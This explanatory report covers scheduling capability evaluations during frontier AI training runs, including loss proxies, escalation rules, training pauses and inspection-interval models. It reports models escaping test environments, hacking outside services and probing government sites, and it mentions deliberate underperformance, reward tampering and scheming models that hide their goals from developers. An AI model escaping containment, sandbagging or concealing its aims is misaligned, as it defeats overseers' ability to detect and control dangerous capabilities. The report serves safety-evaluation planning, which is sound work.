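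Developers can predict loss well in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The formula by Tissue and colleagues predicted loss with an error of about 0.2%.

It is harder to predict when the loss will reach a given level, such as the level at which the developer's last model began to solve hacking tasks. In the earlier example with a constant learning rate, the loss fell by only 0.007 over the last tenth of training, or ten days of the hypothetical run. An error of 0.2% in the predicted loss, or about 0.0055, would therefore move the predicted date by about eight days.

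A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its loss improves only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.50. A second model answers 85% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is higher, at 0.70, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss.

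### The 2026 exchange on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which started a public argument about how much loss reveals. Pachocki proposed that developers use such figures in shared safety standards. They would jointly set ceilings on progress, measured partly by loss, and none would train past a ceiling until methods for understanding and monitoring AI systems had reached a specified standard.

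overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) calculates how quickly loss fell across the 13 models OpenAI listed, all of which OpenAI had measured on the same held-out data from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A developer that extended the old trend for nine months from February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the new trend gives about 0.12.

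gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. The sharp fall could therefore reflect OpenAI catching up rather than a lasting acceleration. In that case, the new trend would be a poor basis for forecasts.

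The measurements may also be less comparable than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used a small amount of held-out text and changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a loss of 1.00 per token is no worse than the old 0.90, since both total 900. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total loss on a text by the same token count.

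Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this objection:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
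|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had losses between 0.902 and 0.904. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The index combines results from many benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic uses the same method as the research group Epoch AI, but adds its own internal benchmarks. On Epoch AI's version, the best models gained about 13 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. If the two scales are similar, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 20 months of progress at the frontier, even though loss barely changed between those two models.

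Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A developer therefore has good reason to test sooner when loss is unusually low, but no reason to delay a test just because loss hasn't changed.

Loss has other problems as a basis for limits between companies. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's concern that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, with a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would also track the model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

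The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had raised similar objections two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The paper gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick easily but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. And companies could keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. The paper still supports the proposal, because it would slow development and give companies a standard to improve.

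A developer that tracks its own model's loss during a single run avoids several of these problems. It has no reason to cheat, and it can keep the same tokenizer and held-out text throughout. But it still can't use pretraining loss to track what reinforcement learning adds.

### Signals from the tasks themselves

A model that fails every hacking task scores zero, however close it came to succeeding. A developer can distinguish near misses from complete failures by measuring the probability the model gives to a known correct answer. If the answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 70%, it produces the whole answer 0.08% of the time. At 80% per token this rises to 1.2%, and at 90% to 12%. The developer can measure the improvement from 70% to 80% directly, although a test with one attempt per question would show almost no change.

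No general figure exists for how many days of warning this gives. The probability rose in close correlation with compute on most of Schaeffer and colleagues' science questions, but similar measures stayed flat for a time in Du and colleagues' models. The method also requires a known answer. If a model finds a way into a network that the developer never thought of, the probability of the expected attack would not reveal it.

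Repeated sampling works with any task that a program can grade. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024), Shengding Hu and colleagues kept sampling answers until one passed, which let them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. They used these measurements from smaller models to predict the coding performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%. But on some tasks, performance accelerated in a way the standard formula could not fit.

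If the hypothetical model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 90% chance of producing no successes. With 10,000 attempts, the developer can expect about ten successes, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. At 200,000 tokens per attempt, the 10,000 attempts cost $14,000. Suppose the rate is 0.1% on day 40 and 1% on day 55. If it keeps growing tenfold every 15 days, it will reach 10% on day 70. The developer has at most 15 days of warning, because it can't calculate the growth rate until it has the second measurement. The forecast depends on that growth rate continuing, which the developer has to check with later samples.

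For long tasks, measuring partial progress can take less compute than measuring success on the whole task. Google DeepMind researchers proposed dividing a task into stages, starting the model at the beginning of each one, and multiplying the success rates. If a model completes five stages with success rates of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the estimate for the whole task is 0.7%. Twenty attempts at each stage are enough for a rough estimate, whereas 100 attempts at the whole task would have about an even chance of producing no successes. The stage results also show where the model fails most often. If its success rate on the last stage rose from 20% to 60%, the estimate for the whole task would triple.

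The estimate tends to be too low, which is more dangerous in a warning than being too high. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that it underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. This can happen, for example, when a model skips a milestone or reaches the goal by another route.

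### Fine-tuned checkpoints and internal structure

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability before it appears in ordinary tests. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models that still performed at chance on a task. The models then began to succeed at an earlier point in scaling, with the size of the shift depending on the amount of fine-tuning data. The researchers fitted a curve to results from different amounts of data to predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times the compute would do better than chance.

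By day 100, the hypothetical run has used four times as much compute as by day 25. The developer could take five checkpoints from the first 25 days and fine-tune each on four amounts of data, up to a billion tokens. The 20 fine-tuning runs would cost at most about $42,000, not counting the tests and examples. But the method predicts only that an ability will begin to appear, so it can't predict when the model will reach a threshold such as 50% success on hacking tasks. It also needs good training examples, and the fine-tuned copies may be dangerous.

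Changes inside a network sometimes come before changes in its scores. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed this in a tiny network trained on modular addition. The researchers worked out how the finished network solved the problems, then measured how strongly earlier checkpoints relied on the same method. The network developed this method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, but its accuracy on new problems rose to nearly perfect only after that.

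That is a long warning, but the researchers needed the fully trained model to know what to measure. The attention changes that Chen and colleagues found in BERT also came before its grammar scores rose. Neither study measured how early or how accurately such signals would predict an ability such as breaking into a computer network. For now, internal measures are more useful for deciding when to run an extra test than for forecasting abilities.

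### Comparing scores with a forecast

Any of these signals is easier to interpret if the developer has written down what it expects. Checkpoint capability estimation, a 2024 proposal, makes this a formal procedure:

1. Before training, use earlier or smaller models to predict the score at each planned checkpoint, with a margin of error.
2. Record the predictions so that nobody can adjust them later.
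3. Give each checkpoint a light evaluation.
4. Test the checkpoint more closely if its score falls outside the predicted range.

Surprisingly low scores matter as well as high ones. A low score may come from a broken tool or a model that is deliberately underperforming, and in either case the developer can't rely on it.

The procedure depends on accurate forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues used much smaller models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores for both models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points.

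Forecasts of agent scores have been less accurate. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which predicts a general measure of ability and then uses it to predict agent scores. For the start of 2026, they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, of 54% for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. The best models reached about 74% with a minimal scaffold, 20 points above the first forecast, and the best published score was about 81%, 6 points below the second. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

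The table shows how much forecast errors affect the alarm. Suppose the developer expects a checkpoint to solve 20% of 200 short hacking tasks. Chance alone gives the score a standard error of 2.8 points. The developer combines this with the typical forecast error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, then sets the alarm at the forecast plus twice the combined error.

| Typical forecast error | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 30% |
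|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 54 of 200 | 84% |
| 4 points | 60 of 200 | 53% |
| 7 points | 71 of 200 | 5% |

With an error of 7 points, the developer would almost never notice that the model was solving 50% more tasks than expected. Adding tasks would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the forecast.

### An escalation rule

An escalation rule specifies which result from a cheap test leads to a more expensive one. For the hypothetical run, the developer could give a checkpoint the 200 short tasks every day and order an agent test if any of the following happens:

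- the score is at least two combined errors above the forecast
- the score reaches a fixed warning level, even if the developer predicted it
- repeated sampling produces the first success on a long task that no earlier checkpoint had solved
- the training data or method changes.

It would order a full evaluation if the agent test reached its own warning level. It would also run an agent test every 10 days, whatever the cheap tests showed.

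The fixed warning level is necessary because a dangerous capability can develop as forecast and so cause no surprise. The level should stay the same after a false alarm. If the developer raises both the forecast and the warning level each time the model exceeds them, it can explain away a steady rise in capability.

Suppose the forecast for day 53 is 20%, with a typical error of 4 points, and the model solves 61 of the 200 tasks, above the alarm level of 60. The developer starts an agent test that day and learns on day 55 that the model succeeds on 12% of agent tasks, above the warning level of 10%. On day 56, the developer restricts access and begins a full evaluation. Without the alarm, it would have saved a checkpoint on day 60 for the next agent test, received the result on day 62 and acted on day 63, a week later.

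If the forecasts are right on average and their margins are accurate, a daily test has about a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Over 100 days, the developer can expect an average of 2.3 false alarms, which would cost about $32,000 at $14,000 per agent test. Because a false alarm leads only to an extra agent test, the developer doesn't need the stricter correction for repeated testing that it would use before declaring a model dangerous.

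### When the proxy stays flat

The rule fails if a capability rises while the proxies stay flat. For example, a developer might run an agent test only when pretraining loss has fallen by 0.02 since the last test. Starting from GPT-4o, it would test GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137, but skip o3, which scores 149 with a loss of about 0.90.

The same thing happened across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling slowly then. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

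Test scores, like loss, can miss a gain in capability. When the OLMo 2 team added mathematics and instructions to its final training data, the GSM8K score rose by 18 points while MMLU didn't change. A developer that watched only MMLU would have missed the gain. Developers should therefore choose proxies close to the dangerous task and replace those that no longer change with training. During reinforcement learning, for example, they could track partial progress on hacking tasks instead of pretraining loss.

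Even good proxies mainly shorten the average exposure window. Suppose the daily test catches 80% of dangerous changes on the first checkpoint after they happen, and the scheduled agent tests catch the rest. Results from an agent test take two days and action takes another. The table compares this with agent tests every three days and no proxy:

| Schedule | Approximate cost | Average window | Longest window |
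|---|---|---|---|
| Daily proxy, agent tests on alarm and every 10 days | $180,000 | 4.4 days | 13 days |
| Agent tests every 3 days, no proxy | $460,000 | 4.5 days | 6 days |

The proxy gives almost the same average for less than half the cost, but the longest window is more than twice as long. The 80% is also an assumption based on past runs, and a new training method could lower it without the developer noticing. A developer can safely use a proxy to schedule an agent test earlier, but it should set the longest interval between agent tests as if it had no proxy.

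## Deciding whether to pause training while an evaluation runs

Agent tests take a few days, but a full evaluation takes two weeks or more, so the developer has to decide whether to keep training in the meantime. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model saves a checkpoint on day 50 and starts a 14-day evaluation. If training continues, the model will have processed another 5.6 trillion tokens, 14% of the run, by the time the result arrives on day 64. If training stops, 14,000 chips sit idle at $840,000 a day, for a total of about $11.8 million. That is 37 times the $320,000 the evaluation itself might cost.

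### What a pause buys

A pause stops the model from becoming more capable while the developer waits, but it doesn't shorten the exposure window in days. If the day-50 checkpoint already has a dangerous capability, a thief has the same two weeks to steal it whether or not training continues. A developer worried about theft should restrict access to the weights on day 50, without waiting for the result.

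Pausing helps most when the model is close to the threshold but hasn't reached it. If the developer is confident that the model needs at least 15 more days of training to reach it, the developer can keep training, because the result will be ready on day 64 and the developer can act on day 65. If the model might need only 9 more days, the developer can train until day 59 and then pause for the last 5 days of the evaluation. The table compares this with other choices.

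| Choice after saving the day-50 checkpoint | Training added by day 64 | Idle chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 days | None |
| Pause for 2 days, then continue | 12 days | $1.7 million |
| Continue for 9 days, then pause | 9 days | $4.2 million |
| Train at half speed | 7 days | $5.9 million |
| Pause throughout | None | $11.8 million |

The two-day pause makes sense if the developer runs an agent test on the same checkpoint. It gets that result on day 52 and resumes only if the score is well below the warning level.

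Pausing never saves money on compute. A developer that continues loses the same $11.8 million as a pause would cost only if the result is bad and it discards the last 14 days of training. With a 5% chance of a bad result, the expected waste from continuing is about $590,000. A pause therefore has to be justified by the harm it prevents. At the same 5%, it is worth the cost if it would prevent more than $235 million of damage in the bad case, counting only damage that the extra 14 days of training would make possible. A major cyberattack could cost more than that, but most of the cost would fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will continue too often.

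### What else a pause costs

Delaying the release can cost more than leaving the chips idle. If the finished model would bring in $2 billion a year more than its predecessor, a 14-day delay loses about $77 million in revenue. Other projects waiting for the cluster also start late. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

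Competitors may also gain ground during a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause training if capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe. This is a serious objection to an open-ended pause by one company, but a much weaker one to a 14-day wait, which gives a competitor at most two weeks.

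The developer can recover much of the chip cost by giving the cluster other work, such as smaller experiments or customer requests. If that work is worth 70% as much as the training, the loss falls from $11.8 million to $3.5 million. One good use is to anneal a copy of the day-50 checkpoint over 5% of the run's tokens, which takes the whole cluster five days. The developer has to prepare such work in advance, though, and none of it brings the release date forward.

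### Choosing between the options

Continuing to train during an evaluation is reasonable early in pretraining, when the model is far below the warning level and takes no actions. The remaining risk is that the model crosses the threshold during the evaluation and nobody notices until after day 64. The developer can reduce this risk by running agent tests on newer checkpoints while the full evaluation of the older one continues.

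A second option is to keep training but bar staff from using the new checkpoint for anything except safety tests. OpenAI has done something similar. It paused internal deployment of a model while it built new safeguards, which Mowshowitz praises in his commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. The restriction protects against misuse by employees and unauthorised actions by a model working inside the company, but it doesn't address theft or what the model does during reinforcement learning. It is most useful late in the run, when staff would otherwise start using the model.

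Delaying only the public release leaves more risk. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that a misaligned model used inside a company could shape its successors long before the public sees any of them. The essay's example of such a delay is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24, 2026, and had not released to the public four months later.

Training at half speed delays the model from crossing a threshold but doesn't stop it from doing so. It suits a developer that has other work for half of its chips and only a vague idea of how far the model is from the threshold.

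A developer can make pauses much cheaper by setting gates, which are points that training may not pass until a particular result is in. In the hypothetical run, the developer switches to new data on day 90, so it could save a checkpoint for full evaluation on day 76 and require the result before the switch. If the evaluation finishes on time, training doesn't pause. If it runs four days late, the wait costs $3.4 million. However, the evidence is 14 days old when training reaches the gate, and a capability can still appear between gates. Gates are most valuable just before a change that could make the model much more dangerous, such as new data on hacking or reinforcement learning with internet access. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines create a gate of this kind because they call for safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

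The last option is to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes doing this when a model shows signs of misalignment, such as tampering with its reward. The developer finds the likely cause, rewinds fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. Going back from day 64 to day 50 discards $11.8 million of training, which the developer has to pay for again to return to the same point. Rolling back is a good response when a bad dataset or a faulty grader has taught the model an unwanted behaviour, but a poor one to a dangerous capability, because the same training will probably produce it again. The later checkpoint also remains dangerous until the developer deletes every copy.

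### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) describes the company's first pause in development over safety. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. The company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including the cost of the pause.

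OpenAI had a separate concern about Astra, a model that had played no part in the hack. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. On August 18, it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

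OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, and 25 days after the first announcement, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so as part of the extra work OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 newer flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and wrote working attacks for them.

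In the hypothetical run, 25 days would be a quarter of the training. OpenAI avoided that much delay by tightening its controls as soon as it could no longer rule out the capability. This is a good rule for other developers too, especially for precautions that are easy to reverse.

Another pause came in late September, after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20 by using a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A developer that relies on pausing should rehearse it, because a failed shutdown adds to the reaction time.

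*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to abandon that model and start a new run. It would resume other work only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

On November 30, Anthropic delayed a pretraining run that had not yet begun. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the wait of at least six weeks would allow the company to improve security and alignment, and was not a response to a specific incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the run will start in January at the earliest. Waiting before a run avoids interrupting it, so the developer can plan other work for the chips.

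| Pause | Reason | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Hugging Face hack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Safer research environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Evaluations of Astra | Astra work below the new security standard | Meeting the standard |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | The hack and the Astra results | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
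| OpenAI, late September | Escape on September 20 | Training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | Tested fixes |
| Anthropic, from November | No specific incident | Next pretraining run, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Evaluation results contributed to two of these pauses, but the company did not stop training just to wait for a result in either case. The conditions for resuming concerned security, monitoring and alignment, and OpenAI restarted its largest run before it announced the final verdict on Astra's capabilities. The cases show that a company can stop frontier training for weeks and start it again, but they are weak evidence that a company would do so while a test was pending and nothing had gone wrong.

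The two kinds of pause also need different plans. While waiting for a capability result, a developer stops training but keeps the evaluation running, and can move the idle chips to other work. In a security pause, the evaluation may have to stop too, because it runs in the same unsafe environment. OpenAI's September pause covered both training and evaluations. A developer that expects a test result in 14 days should therefore keep a secure, separate cluster for testing, because a security problem could otherwise delay the result by weeks.

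### How much time evaluators get

Outside evaluators have often had less than the 14 days assumed here. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it.

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days |
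| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

An evaluation can end without a conclusion if the evaluators have too little time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. A developer that had paused training for such an evaluation would have to decide how to proceed without an assessment, and treating the lack of one as a pass would give developers a reason to set short deadlines.

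METR's evaluations give a better idea of a realistic lag. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on August 1. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it took 10 days to produce preliminary findings. Neither figure includes the time between saving the checkpoint and handing it over.

The European code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. That is four weeks, or 28% of the length of the hypothetical run. Pausing that long would leave $23.5 million of chip time idle. Few developers would accept several such pauses per run, so evaluations this thorough will mostly have to run alongside training or before a planned gate.

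Companies disclose less about how much time their own staff have for evaluations. Internal teams can start as soon as a checkpoint exists and reuse their tools from the last one, so they should get results sooner. They may still need weeks, though. In the Astra case, OpenAI took a few days to reach a preliminary answer, then more than three weeks to publish a firm one.

### A waiting period before internal use

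A fixed waiting period would guarantee evaluators some time without stopping training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed a law under which developers could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. To begin the wait, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named checkpoint for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model already at large.

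The rule would let the developer keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered also blocking the next stage of training, but rejected this because it would reward developers for submitting fewer checkpoints. In the hypothetical run, if each submitted checkpoint stopped training for 10 days, submitting ten would add 100 days and $84 million of idle chip time, while submitting one would add only 10 days. The developer would have a strong incentive to test only once, which would lengthen the exposure window. annawang also objected that better training methods would accumulate during a halt and allow a sudden jump once it ended.

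Under the version that lets training continue, the developer benefits from submitting checkpoints more often. If it submits one every day, its staff can always use a checkpoint that is 10 days old, but if it submits one every 30 days, the newest one they can use may be almost 40 days old.

The proposal still has gaps. Reinforcement learning counts as training, so the model could take actions with tools throughout the wait. The wait could also end before the evaluation does. With a 10-day wait and a 14-day evaluation, staff could start using the model four days before the result. Requiring both a minimum wait and a completed evaluation would fix this. Someone also has to decide when a model is capable enough for the rule to apply. annawang would apply it to a whole model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and checking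 for this requires regular tests.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a related but narrower rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for laws that include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, though it could use the model for other work. Anthropic will try a 14-day version that starts when training ends. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses 14 days as far too short.

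Estimates of the effect on AI progress are modest:

- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up, would delay it by about two weeks.
- Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one, because companies would carry on research with their previous model.

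Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also calculates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the actual setback would be slightly longer.

A waiting period that barely slows the field can still be worthwhile if it allows time for testing, so its length should be compared with the evaluation lag. Fourteen days is just enough for the full evaluation in the hypothetical run, with no time left to discuss the result, and is less than METR needed for GPT-5. Testing that begins after training also can't reveal a dangerous capability in the middle of a run.

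### Assessments that run alongside training

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine a training run while it is under way. These assessments would cover the stages after pretraining and have three levels of access. Evaluators could test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the data and the model's recorded attempts at training tasks, or review how the developer responded to warning signs.

The main purpose is to detect scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer. Apollo expects that a model learning to scheme will do it clumsily at first and reveal some of its reasoning, but that by the end of training it might have learned to leave no visible trace. Apollo thinks there is a somewhat more than 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. If so, a developer who pauses to study only the latest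 checkpoint could miss evidence that an earlier one would have provided.

Reviewing the developer's responses addresses a weakness of rolling back. If a developer sees worrying reasoning, rolls back, changes the data and repeats this until the reasoning looks harmless, it may have removed the warning sign without fixing the problem. Each decision could be sensible on its own, so a reviewer would need a record of all of them to see the pattern.

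Apollo doesn't expect these assessments to delay releases, because they run in parallel with training. But they require access to some of a company's most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests working on the developer's own machines, limiting how much data can leave them, and starting with old runs or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints. The methods are also immature. Nobody has yet observed a scheming model emerge in real training, so evaluators can't be sure their tests would detect one. Developers have little commercial reason to look for a problem that doesn't make the product worse. As a first step that companies could take now, Apollo recommends that outside evaluators supply a fixed set of tests for developers to run on their own checkpoints.

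Parallel assessment has the same lag as any other test that doesn't stop training. If outsiders need three weeks to examine the day-50 checkpoint, the hypothetical model will be at day 71 when they report. The developer could agree in advance that training won't pass day 90 until it has responded to their findings. It would then have 19 days to investigate, and the chips would sit idle only if it took longer than that to respond.

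## Choosing the interval with inspection models

Testing checkpoints more often costs more but shortens the time a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Engineers face the same trade-off with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. If a hospital's standby generator breaks, the hospital finds out only at the next inspection or power cut. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* gives stored missiles as another example, since their parts deteriorate and engineers have to check them to learn whether they would still work.

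Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard model for choosing inspection intervals in 1963. *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance* (Chipoyera, 2017) sets out its assumptions. A fault appears at a random time and stays hidden until the next inspection, which always finds it. Each inspection costs a fixed amount and does no damage. The owner also loses a fixed amount for every day the fault goes undetected. In a training run, the fault is a capability crossing its threshold, and the inspection is a capability test.

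### The periodic rule

Let c be the cost of a test and d the loss for each day that a dangerous capability goes undetected. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per day that the model crosses the threshold, given that it has not done so yet. With a test every T days, the developer spends c/T a day on testing. A crossing goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the expected cost per day is

c/T + h × d × T/2.

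This is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + hd/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(hd)).

Suppose a test costs $200,000, between the $14,000 agent test and the $320,000 full evaluation priced earlier. A hazard rate of 0.003 per day gives the hypothetical model a 26% chance of crossing the threshold during its 100 days. If each undetected day costs $5 million, the best interval is √(400,000/15,000), or about 5 days. If it costs $50 million, the interval falls to about 1.6 days.

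The formula is a good approximation when a crossing within any single interval is unlikely. *Inspection Policies* gives the exact condition, e^(hT) − 1 − hT = hc/d. Solving it for the $5 million case gives 5.15 days instead of 5.16. The Young–Daly rule for saving checkpoints has the same square-root form, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies that rule to a pretraining run on 504 chips.

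The square root makes the rule less sensitive to estimation errors. If the true hazard rate is twice the developer's estimate, the total cost is only 6% higher than the minimum. If the true daily loss is ten times the estimate, the interval is about three times the best length and the total cost is 74% higher than the minimum.

The same model shows when a single test at the end of the run is enough. With a final test already planned for day 100, an extra test on day t is worth its cost if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold by then is more than

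1/(1 + (d/c) × (100 − t)).

On day 50, at a daily loss of $5 million, this is 1 in 1,251. A developer that tests only the finished model must therefore be very confident that nothing happens in the first half of the run, or believe that an undetected capability does little harm.

The rule assumes that the developer can always buy another test at the same price. It gives an interval of 6.5 days for a $320,000 full evaluation, but each evaluation occupies a team of specialists for two weeks, so the developer would need more than two teams to keep that schedule.

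### When the hazard rate changes

The hazard rate is close to zero in the first days of pretraining and may jump when the data change. J. B. Keller dealt with this in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) by replacing the list of inspection dates with an inspection density, n(t), the number of inspections per day around day t. Testing then costs c × n(t) a day, and a crossing waits an average of 1/(2n(t)) days for the next test. The expected cost per day is c × n(t) + h(t) × d/(2n(t)), which is smallest when

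n(t) = √(h(t) × d/(2c)).

The interval around day t is 1/n(t), so this is the periodic rule with that day's hazard rate. The table applies it to the hypothetical run, using a daily loss of $5 million and illustrative hazard rates.

| Part of the run | Hazard rate per day | Best interval | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 50 | 0.001 | 8.9 days | 5.6 |
| Days 50 to 90 | 0.003 | 5.2 days | 7.7 |
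| Days 90 to 100, with new data | 0.012 | 2.6 days | 3.9 |

The hazard rate is 12 times as high at the end as at the start, but the developer tests only about 3.5 times as often. The total cost is about 10% lower than with the best evenly spaced schedule. This saving is small and depends on a forecast of the hazard rate that may be wrong, but the shorter intervals at the end also reduce the longest exposure window when the risk is highest.

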